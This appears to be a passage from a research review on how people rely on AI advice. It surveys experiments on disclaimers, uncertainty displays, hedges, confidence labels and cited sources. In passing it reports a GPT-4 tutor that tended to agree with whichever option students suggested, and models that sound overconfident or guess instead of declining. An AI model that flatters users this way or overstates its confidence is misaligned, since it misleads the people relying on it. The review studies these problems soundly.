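Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave people both good and bad advice, so their experiment can separate skepticism from sensitivity. They recruited 400 people online. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice, and the others saw one of these versions:

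- **Disclaimer:** The advice ended with a sentence beginning "Remember to verify this information", which explained that the AI might not know the full context.
- **Uncertainty highlighting:** Words to which the model had assigned a low probability appeared in red (below about 37%) or pink (below about 61%).
- **Implicit answer:** The AI argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out what it was recommending.

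The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. Advice is good if it would have improved the person's answer. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

| | LSAT: followed good / bad advice | LSAT: d′ | LSAT: c | Jars: followed good / bad advice | Jars: d′ | Jars: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% / 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 | 80% / 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
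| Disclaimer | 71% / 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 | 74% / 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| Highlighting | 52% / 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 80% / 58% | 0.64 | −0.52 |
| Implicit answer | 58% / 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 | 45% / 45% | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Overreliance fell in every row, but so did useful reliance in most. On the LSAT questions, highlighting mainly made people more skeptical. They followed bad advice 18 percentage points less often and good advice 14 points less often, although the drop for good advice could be chance (p = 0.1). In the jar task, highlighting made little difference to how many people moved more than halfway to the AI's number, but fewer adopted that number outright. That share fell from 47% to 30% for good advice and from 32% to 23% for bad advice.

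One likely reason is that the colours didn't mark errors. A model can assign a low probability to a word in a true statement because a synonym would fit just as well, and it can assign high probabilities to the words of a false one. Bo and colleagues didn't tell participants how the system chose the highlighted words. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the comparison group did.

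The implicit answer had the worst result on the jars, where people followed bad advice as often as good advice. They had to finish the AI's calculation to find out what it recommended, and Bo and colleagues suspect that many decided it wasn't worth the effort.

The disclaimer had different effects on the two tasks. On the jars task, it seems to have made people slightly more skeptical, since sensitivity didn't change and the criterion rose. Neither fall in the table is statistically significant by itself, but the average weight of advice fell significantly. On the LSAT task, people who saw the disclaimer followed less of the bad advice and, if anything, more of the good advice. Of the three interventions, only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT task.

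Bo and colleagues report the most encouraging result for a plain disclaimer in a study of decisions, but the evidence is weak. They measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), the only significant result among 12 comparisons of the ratio. Their p-values appear to be one-sided, because the test gave 0.5 for two identical rates, where a two-sided test would give about 1. A two-sided p-value for the disclaimer would be about 0.08. The gap between the rates of following good and bad advice widened from 10 percentage points to 27. If each rate comes from about 85 decisions, the 95% interval for that 17-point increase runs from roughly −3 to 37 points.

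If the improvement is real, it may be because an LSAT question contains everything needed to test an answer. Someone who reads "remember to verify" can check the answer against the passage, whereas nobody can count the hidden beans in a photograph. But people who saw the disclaimer spent hardly any longer on the advice than people who didn't, which would be surprising if they were checking it. Bo and colleagues suggest instead that the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of accepting the AI's recommendations.

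None of the interventions significantly changed how many questions people got right. Across all groups, accuracy on the LSAT rose from 36% to 46% with the AI's advice. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen the correct answer when either they or the AI had it.

Half the advice in this experiment was bad, which makes skepticism look more useful than it would be with a more reliable AI. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of the cases where it disagrees with the user. If highlighting had the same effect as on the LSAT, it would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were about 15 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

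### Discrediting AI as a source

A disclaimer might fail because it doesn't explain why an AI goes wrong. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a fuller warning. They called it a source-focused inoculation because it was meant to make people more resistant to the misleading material they read afterwards.

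In their first experiment, 603 Americans read an article, which for most was a one-sided case for trickle-down economics that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. One group first read a 174-word explanation that AI systems absorb human biases and can state falsehoods. Another group saw the standard ChatGPT disclaimer after the article. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements about trickle-down economics and their trust in AI-generated information.

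The inoculation lowered trust in AI but didn't reduce the article's influence on people's views. The disclaimer had no significant effect on either. In a Bayesian analysis, for each warning, the data on the article's influence were nearly six times as likely if the warning had no effect as if it had one.

In the second experiment, with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues filled the article with fabricated experts and statistics. They also lengthened the inoculation to 301 words and warned specifically about invented evidence. Trust fell again, but the drop in the article's influence was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Another group read the article and then a 77-word debunking, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarised criticisms of the theory. The debunking reduced the article's influence. When people read both the inoculation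 and the debunking, their views did not differ significantly from those of people who had never read the misleading article.

The standardised effect was 0.36 for debunking and 0.25 for inoculation, a difference well within chance, so the data don't show that debunking works and warning doesn't. Debunking also required someone to have already found the errors, which is an overseer's job.

The researchers suggest that inoculated readers distrusted the source but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in its arguments, so they had no successful check to act on.

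*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* reports a better result for the same approach. Its 400 participants read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-generated one about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, and others also did an educational activity. Both interventions lowered trust in AI and reduced the article's influence on beliefs. Adding the activity strengthened the effect, but the article still had some influence.

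This contradicts Spearing's experiments less than it seems to. If an explanation has a modest real effect, that effect could easily be statistically significant in one experiment of this size and not in another. None of these experiments can show a sensitivity effect, because no participant read an accurate AI-generated article on the same subject.

### Results in favour of disclaimers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest sensitivity effect. In the study, 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 GPT-3.5 answers to general-knowledge questions. Six answers were accurate, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained blatant ones. About half the participants saw this warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

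| | Average rating without warning (1 to 5) | Average rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers but not of accurate ones. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.008), and accurate answers were rated high enough that their ratings could have fallen too. This counts against the prediction that a general disclaimer would either do nothing or make users skeptical of all answers unless they had a quick way to check them. Participants spent about 43 seconds on each answer, or 13 minutes in total, so most probably relied on what they already knew instead of looking things up.

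However, Nahar and colleagues asked everyone to judge accuracy, which few people do deliberately when they use a chatbot to get something done. The warning had less effect on what participants did with the answers than on how they rated them. They pressed "dislike" more often on false answers but were no less likely to press "like" or "share". Even with the warning, they rated only 32% of the subtle fabrications as inaccurate, compared with 25% without it.

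Disclaimers may also have helped in a university classroom. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students in a Canadian database course a GPT-4 tutor for a spring 2024 assignment, which 199 students completed. For half of the students, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply with a disclaimer in its own words, such as a reminder to double-check the analysis. Students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help.

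The tutor did badly on this question. Students could select several options, including "None of these", and when they asked whether a particular option was correct, the model tended to agree. Students lost an average of 0.10 of a mark out of 1 by consulting it, while becoming more confident in their answers. Those who saw disclaimers lost 0.05, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't (p = 0.06).

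The researchers describe this as less reliance on misguided advice. That is plausible but goes slightly beyond the evidence. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the number of changes students made to their answers didn't differ significantly either (1.04 with disclaimers, 1.26 without). Because the tutor's advice on this question was mostly harmful, the study also can't show whether disclaimers made students less likely to follow good advice.

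*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) reports a pilot with a system that answered questions from a US history textbook. Participants answered 18 multiple-choice questions with no warning, the standard ChatGPT notice, or a warning tailored to the problem in each answer.

| | No warning | Standard notice | Tailored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI's answer was accurate | 100% | 97% | 100% |
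| Correct when it contained subtle errors | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Correct when it contained obvious errors | 56% | 69% | 81% |

Both warnings appear to have raised sensitivity, but there were only six people in each group, so one or two who knew American history well could account for much of the difference. People also did worse on the "obvious" errors than on the subtle ones, which suggests they weren't as obvious as the researchers intended. The tailored warnings also had a practical drawback. One participant asked why a system that could warn about an answer couldn't just give the right one.

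### The results by type of effect

Several of these experiments don't fit neatly into one of the three categories, usually because the researchers tested only wrong outputs.

| Experiment | Intervention | Outputs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | Standard notice | Neither right nor wrong | No effect, imprecise |
| Spearing and colleagues | Standard notice | Misleading only | No effect |
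| Spearing and colleagues | Inoculation | Misleading only | Less trust, no significant effect on beliefs |
| *Active Inoculation* | Inoculation, with or without an activity | Misleading only | Skepticism or sensitivity |
| Bo and colleagues (classroom) | Disclaimer in replies | Mostly wrong | Skepticism or sensitivity, if real |
| Bo and colleagues (jars) | Disclaimer | Good and bad | Small skepticism effect |
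| Bo and colleagues (LSAT and jars) | Highlighting | Good and bad | Skepticism |
| Bo and colleagues (LSAT and jars) | Implicit answer | Good and bad | Mostly skepticism, with sensitivity lower on the jars |
| Bo and colleagues (LSAT) | Disclaimer | Good and bad | Sensitivity, weak evidence |
| Nahar and colleagues | Warning on every answer | Accurate and false | Sensitivity, in ratings |
| Zhu and colleagues | Standard notice or tailored warning | Accurate and false | Sensitivity, tiny sample |

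General disclaimers have done somewhat better in these experiments than judges' instructions did with mock jurors. Leaving aside the highlighting and the implicit answer, the studies that included both right and wrong outputs mostly suggest that disclaimers increase sensitivity, but this evidence consists of one solid result on ratings, one doubtful result on decisions and a pilot study.

### Wording, placement and timing

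The standard notice had no effect on the medical students or Spearing's readers. The two experiments led by Bo used a disclaimer in the AI's voice that told people to verify the answer and gave a reason. It seemed to help on the LSAT and in the classroom, so wording could matter. But the same text didn't improve sensitivity in the jar task, and the warning in Nahar's experiment was a plain statement with no instruction.

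Placement could plausibly explain why some warnings fail, because people are more likely to read a warning inside a reply than one at the edge of the screen. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested small print, bold print and a banner at the top in a survey of 52 people, who read short passages on finance, medicine and AI. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. This is weak evidence, because people evidently can't report this sort of influence accurately. Those who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 among those who had seen the bold one. A few respondents said that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest about its limits, and so more trustworthy.

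Spearing's inoculation came before the article and the disclaimer came after it, but the two texts differed too much for a comparison to show much about the effect of timing. None of these experiments tested the same warning at different moments, or whether it still worked after weeks of use. Nahar's participants saw their warning 18 times in one sitting, which is less often than a busy user might see one in a day. Both teams led by Bo caution that the effect of a disclaimer may wear off.

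A better explanation may be whether people could tell that an answer was wrong. Participants could compare a general-knowledge answer with what they knew, an LSAT answer with the passage, and the tutor's explanation with their lecture notes. They had much less to check an answer against when it concerned a jar of beans or a fabricated economist, and the medical cases contained no errors. If so, a disclaimer can prompt people to check an answer but doesn't give them a way to check it.

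This explanation fits the results reasonably well, but it is easy to find a pattern in so few experiments after the fact. A fair test would put the same disclaimer on two sets of answers that are equally likely to be wrong, only one of which people can easily check.

### What a disclaimer has to overcome

Two studies from 2026 show how strongly people can be drawn to an AI's answer, though neither tested warnings. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers deliberately used a model that got nearly all of these questions wrong, so their results don't show how often AI misleads people in general.

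In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later one, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Financial incentives helped only a little. When participants with AI earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and were reminded of this before every question, they asked for its advice less often. Their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% achieved by people who faced the same stakes without AI. People lose no money by ignoring a disclaimer, so it would have to be more persuasive than these incentives to prevent overreliance.

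In the other project, people discussed science and logic questions with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently right chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48%.

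These figures also make it doubtful that Kıyak's "behavioural floor" applies to most users. The medical students were judging cases in their own field and read a single piece of feedback. People who talk with a chatbot about questions they find difficult may have much more trust to lose. But feedback gave them information about when this particular chatbot had been wrong, which no general disclaimer contains.

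### Missing measurements

In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest interventions to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects. This fairly describes the trials they cover, but only three of their 18 studies tested a general warning: those by Kıyak, by Spearing, and by Bo, Wan and Anderson. The review doesn't include Nahar's experiment or the classroom study, whose results were among the more favourable to warnings.

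Blanchard and colleagues also call the experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. This seems to conflict with their table, which lists that experiment as examining reliance but not skepticism. Spearing's experiments are better evidence for the claim because the researchers measured trust separately from the article's influence. Trust fell, while the article's influence didn't change significantly.

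A more serious gap is that none of the three trials in the review recorded whether anyone checked the AI's answers, although the standard notice tells people to check important information. Bo, Wan and Anderson used a disclaimer that told people to verify the answer, but they also asked participants not to consult outside sources, to keep their measurements clean. That request ruled out the most obvious ways to verify the answer.

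Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording what people do, such as opening a source or revising an answer. The classroom study has a little evidence of this kind. Students who saw disclaimers wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22 (p = 0.03), and at least one challenged its first answer. They might have been trying to check the tutor's reasoning or to explain the question more clearly. Even if they were checking, asking the same tutor again is a poor check when it tends to agree with whatever the student suggests.

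## Experiments with uncertainty displays, cited sources and required checking

A disclaimer is the same under every answer, so it can't help a user decide which answers to doubt. An uncertainty display uses a number, phrase or highlight to show how likely a particular answer is to be right. A cited source gives the user somewhere to check a particular answer. Either can help users tell right answers from wrong ones, even if they learn nothing about AI in general, but only if it tends to differ between right and wrong answers.

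### Two displays over 100 answers

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a display flags 20 answers as doubtful. An accurate display puts 15 of its flags on wrong answers. Another display places its flags at random, so only about 4 land on wrong answers. A user can't tell from the screen which display they have.

With the accurate display, 75% of the flagged answers and 6% of the others are wrong. With the random one, 20% of each group is wrong, so a flag doesn't indicate whether an answer is more likely to be wrong. A user who rejects every flagged answer and accepts the rest makes 10 errors with the accurate display and 32 with the random one, compared with 20 for a user who accepts all 100 answers.

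Few people follow flags so mechanically. Take the overseer from the first worked example, who accepts 95% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones. Suppose flags make this person stricter, so that they accept only 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones among those flagged, and treat the rest as before. On average, the results are:

| | No display | Accurate display | Random display |
|---|---|---|---|
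| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 76 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 14 | 9.5 | 12.8 |
| d′ | 1.12 | 1.62 | 1.05 |
| c | −1.08 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| Total errors | 18 | 14.3 | 19.2 |

The accurate display raises sensitivity because it makes the overseer stricter with answers that are more likely to be wrong, even though the overseer is no better at judging an answer by reading it. The random display makes the overseer slightly more skeptical, much as a disclaimer under a fifth of the answers would. The highlighting that Bo, Wan and Anderson tested mostly made people more skeptical, so it was probably closer to the random display.

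### Calibration and discrimination

To flag errors accurately, a system needs some information about which of its answers are wrong. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it labels "80% confident" are correct. Discrimination is a separate property. A system discriminates well if it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

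A system can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong answers. If an AI is right 80% of the time and shows "80% confident" under every answer, it is well calibrated, but the display works like a disclaimer that states the AI's overall error rate and doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both properties, in language models and in the people reading their answers. For calibration, they sorted answers into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

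$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\right|$$

Here n is the number of answers in a bin and N the total. An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is perfect. For discrimination, they used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, AUC converts to sensitivity through

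$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the inverse of z.

The 301 participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They never saw the model's internal confidence, which Steyvers and colleagues calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
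|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

These values correspond to a d′ of about 0.9 to 1.1 for the models and 0.3 to 0.4 for people. The models had useful information about their own errors, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. People also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, which left a lot of room for overestimation. All three models are now old, but newer ones write at least as fluently.

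In further experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted explanations that said "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. They also took length as a sign of certainty, trusting long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

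To estimate the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination were both better than with the default explanations. This was a simulation, since no participant saw consistently matched wording. A real system might do better still, because its users could learn that the wording was reliable.

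Even so, matched wording didn't improve people's decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could better tell when the model was wrong, but they didn't know the right answer. The same wording would be more useful to an employee who can pass a doubtful answer to a specialist.

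### Hedges in the first person

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedging with 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Half of the answers opened with a hedge in two of the groups. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but". The table gives the estimated rates. For the group without AI, "agreed" means that they happened to reach the same answer as the AI.

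| | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Agreed when it was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 67% | 52% | 60% | 35% |
| Final answer correct | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| d′ | 0.76 | 1.24 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| c | −0.82 | −0.67 | −0.73 | −0.20 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis that separated right answers from wrong ones suggests that first-person hedges made people more sensitive to whether the AI was right.

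This is odd, because the researchers assigned the hedges at random. A hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, so it couldn't have helped anyone tell them apart. As expected, comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group shows that hedges made people more skeptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the first-person group, a hedge cut agreement with wrong answers from 56% to 48% and with right answers from 93% to 89%, which leaves d′ at about 1.3. In the impersonal group, agreement fell from 67% to 52% for wrong answers and from 95% to 83% for right ones, and d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9.

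The gain in the first-person group must have come from somewhere else. Part of it came from answers without a hedge, where this group agreed with 56% of the wrong ones, compared with 67% in the group that never saw hedges. Perhaps people check an AI more in general when it sometimes sounds unsure. Participants were free to check, and those in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. If so, the hedges worked as a general warning for people who could look things up. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they checked, and the impersonal hedges had no such effect on unhedged answers, so chance may explain some of the pattern.

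People without AI gave the most correct answers, but this result depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If agreement rates stayed the same, people with the unhedged AI would do better than people without AI once it was right on more than about 75% of questions.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. The average intention to rely on it was 2.91 on a five-point scale with first-person hedges, 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that wants people to use its product therefore has a reason to omit hedges or use impersonal ones, which are less effective.

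### Confidence labels in a larger sample

A much larger experiment has since tested cues that don't indicate whether an answer is wrong. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer to a question about houseplant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most participants also saw an indication of high or low confidence, as a label, a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase accompanied by source icons.

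People rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. Right and wrong answers had the same two averages, so the confidence cue moved ratings about as much as correctness did. The researchers found no significant interaction between the cue and correctness, so the two effects roughly add up. The gap between right and wrong answers would have doubled to about 0.3 points if the cue had always matched the truth, and disappeared if it had always been misleading.

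These effects are small. Even wrong answers got an average rating well above the middle of the scale, though one advised watering a snake plant every day and another multiplied force by mass to get acceleration. Participants only rated a screenshot, so the experiment can't show whether the cues would have led them to check anything. Once they learned whether the answer had been right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust in the chatbot.

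The researchers also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident AI had already "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. For a user like her, a high-confidence label on a wrong answer is worse than no label, because she might otherwise have checked the answer.

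Politeness may matter too. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2024), people took a difficult quiz with help from a polite or a neutral chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Unlike most studies of wording, this one scored sensitivity and response bias (another name for the criterion) separately. If the chatbot is equally polite throughout, its politeness can't show which answers are wrong, so any gain in sensitivity has to come from how people read the answers. AI reviewers also have biases. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that longer accounts of supposed checking made some of them reject more correct work without catching more errors.

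### How well models signal their own ignorance

A display based on a model's stated confidence is only as reliable as that confidence. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) describe language models as frequently overconfident, even when their accuracy is questionable. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used were informative, but they were also too high on the multiple-choice questions.

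The clearest way for a model to signal ignorance is to decline to answer. One way to measure this is the guessing rate, which is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it fails to answer correctly.

Suppose model A has a guessing rate of 5% and model B a rate of 60%. For every 100 questions they can't answer correctly, model A gives 5 wrong answers and model B gives 60. Someone used to model A might reasonably take getting an answer at all as a sign that the answer is correct, and would be badly misled by model B.

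The guessing rate has the same limitation as an experiment that tests only wrong outputs. A model that declined every question would score 0%. To tell whether a model declines mainly the questions it would get wrong or is just cautious, readers also need to know how often it declines questions it would have answered correctly. The rate also doesn't show how sure the model sounds when it guesses, which matters if users respond to wording as strongly as they did in Steyvers's experiments.

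### Explanations, sources and contradictions

When the model's confidence is a poor guide, users can still judge an answer by the explanation or sources that come with it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 people and 12 obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The AI's answers varied in whether they were correct, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included three links to sources.

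| The answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ arose because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. On these questions, the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible than the right one.

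Explanations made people agree more with right and wrong answers alike, mostly by making their criterion more lenient. Sources, by contrast, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Without an explanation, sources raised d′, which measures this ability, by about 0.5 and hardly moved the criterion. The difference between their effects on right and wrong answers was statistically significant (p = 0.002). With an explanation present, sources raised d′ by about half as much.

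Yet people clicked on a source for only 22% to 28% of the answers that had any. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the benefit may therefore have come more from the credibility of the linked sites than from their content. This can't be the whole explanation, because credibility alone should have made people agree more with wrong answers too, and they agreed less. Clicking could explain that drop. If people who didn't click behaved as they would have without sources, the 28% who did must have agreed with wrong answers about 36 percentage points less often. That is a large change, but plausible for someone who has just read that the answer is false. In their comments, 45 participants said they had overruled the AI when the sources contradicted it.

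The sources in this experiment were unusually good. Kim and colleagues found them all real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas chatbots also cite pages that don't support the answer or don't exist. Bad sources could be harmful, since some participants said links alone made an answer more credible. Participants were also more confident when sources were present, even on questions the AI got wrong, where average confidence in their final answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although they still gave the AI's wrong answer 68% of the time.

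Hedges might get more people to open the cited sources. In a pilot study reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park added "I'm not sure" to some answers. Participants checked the citation 70% of the time when the answer included the hedge and 30% of the time when it didn't. The pilot had only six participants, so the result only justifies running a proper experiment.

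People can spot a contradiction in an explanation without consulting another source. In Kim's 2025 experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans lived in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People overrelied less on these answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so every contradiction in the experiment indicated an error, but nine of the 12 wrong answers had no such sign. The researchers found these contradictions rather than adding them at random, and the three questions may have been easier in other ways.

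### Evidence on the page and a record of errors

Clicking a link and reading a web page takes time. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues made claims easier to check by putting the evidence in the same window, one click away. In their experiment, 208 people saw a claim, an AI system's verdict on it, the system's certainty as a percentage and two documents the verdict was based on. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of why the system was uncertain. Everyone then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

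Participants found the evidence the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. In an early trial of the task, some people focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the design and added a time limit. People looked at the documents less often when they had an explanation, though they went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed. Those who trusted the system less tended to use the evidence, while those who trusted it more tended to use its explanations, so the people most likely to overrely may be the least likely to check the documents.

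Accurate background information doesn't always protect people from a false claim. In the first of two studies in *When Hallucinations Travel*, 295 participants read standardised information about medications, then read an AI's reply and chose a medication. More severe falsehoods in the reply changed how they understood a risk, despite the information they had already read.

Users can also judge a system by its past errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The rules made it best for participants to bid what the chance was worth to them.

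| Failures in ten attempts | Value of an attempt at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People bid less after seeing more failures, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value of an attempt fell by 20 cents. They undervalued the best tool most. This may be partly rational, since they had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted they would do it well. But overall they seem to have only partly taken in the error rate, which suggests that people may also underreact to a disclaimer that states one.

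The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, because such failures make a tool seem unpredictable. The average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. These averages don't show whether people learned which diagrams to avoid, as they would need to do to become more sensitive.

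### Deciding first and cheaper checks

Some designers change the task instead of relying on users to notice a cue. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues describe cognitive forcing as requiring people to make their own prediction before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and related designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

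Deciding first helps because users can then compare their own answer with the AI's. If the two differ, one of them is wrong. In Kim's 2024 experiment, one group answered the medical questions without AI, and their answers differed from the AI's on 22% of the questions it got right and 65% of those it got wrong. At these rates, if an AI were right on 80 of 100 such questions, users would disagree with about 31 of its answers, 13 of them wrong. The other 69 would include 7 errors. The accurate display in the first example did better, catching 15 errors with 20 flags, but comparing answers doesn't require the AI to estimate when it is wrong.

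How well disagreement with the AI signals an error depends on the user's knowledge. According to Steyvers and colleagues, people without specialist training get about 35% of four-option questions like theirs right. Suppose such a person's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options and are independent of the AI's. They will disagree with 65% of the AI's right answers and 78% of its wrong ones, a d′ of only about 0.4, so deciding before seeing the AI's answer will mostly produce false alarms.

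After flagging an answer, the user still has to resolve the disagreement correctly. In the experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, all participants answered LSAT questions before seeing any advice. When bad advice differed from their first answer, participants given plain advice still switched to it 56% of the time.

The main drawback of having people answer first is the time it takes. Kim's participants without AI took an average of 1.6 minutes per question, so answering 100 questions would take more than two and a half hours before anyone looked at the AI's answers. In many jobs, that would remove the reason for using AI. Forcing people to do part of the work can also make them abandon good advice, as happened in the jar task when Bo, Wan and Anderson had participants finish the AI's calculation themselves.

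Making answers easier to check avoids most of these drawbacks. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking much easier than solving the maze alone. Later results on language models are consistent with this. Explanations that merely argued for an answer increased agreement with wrong answers, while sources, which people could check against the answer, reduced it. None of these experiments repeats the maze studies with a language model, and the approach also requires someone to supply evidence that is relevant and quick to read. Such evidence may not exist for a forecast or a piece of advice.

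An accurate display also helps users find more errors when they have little time for checking. If a user can check only 20 answers, and checking a wrong answer reveals the error half the time, the user will find 7 or 8 errors by checking answers flagged by the accurate display and 2 by checking those flagged by the random one.

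## Trials of training and professional experience

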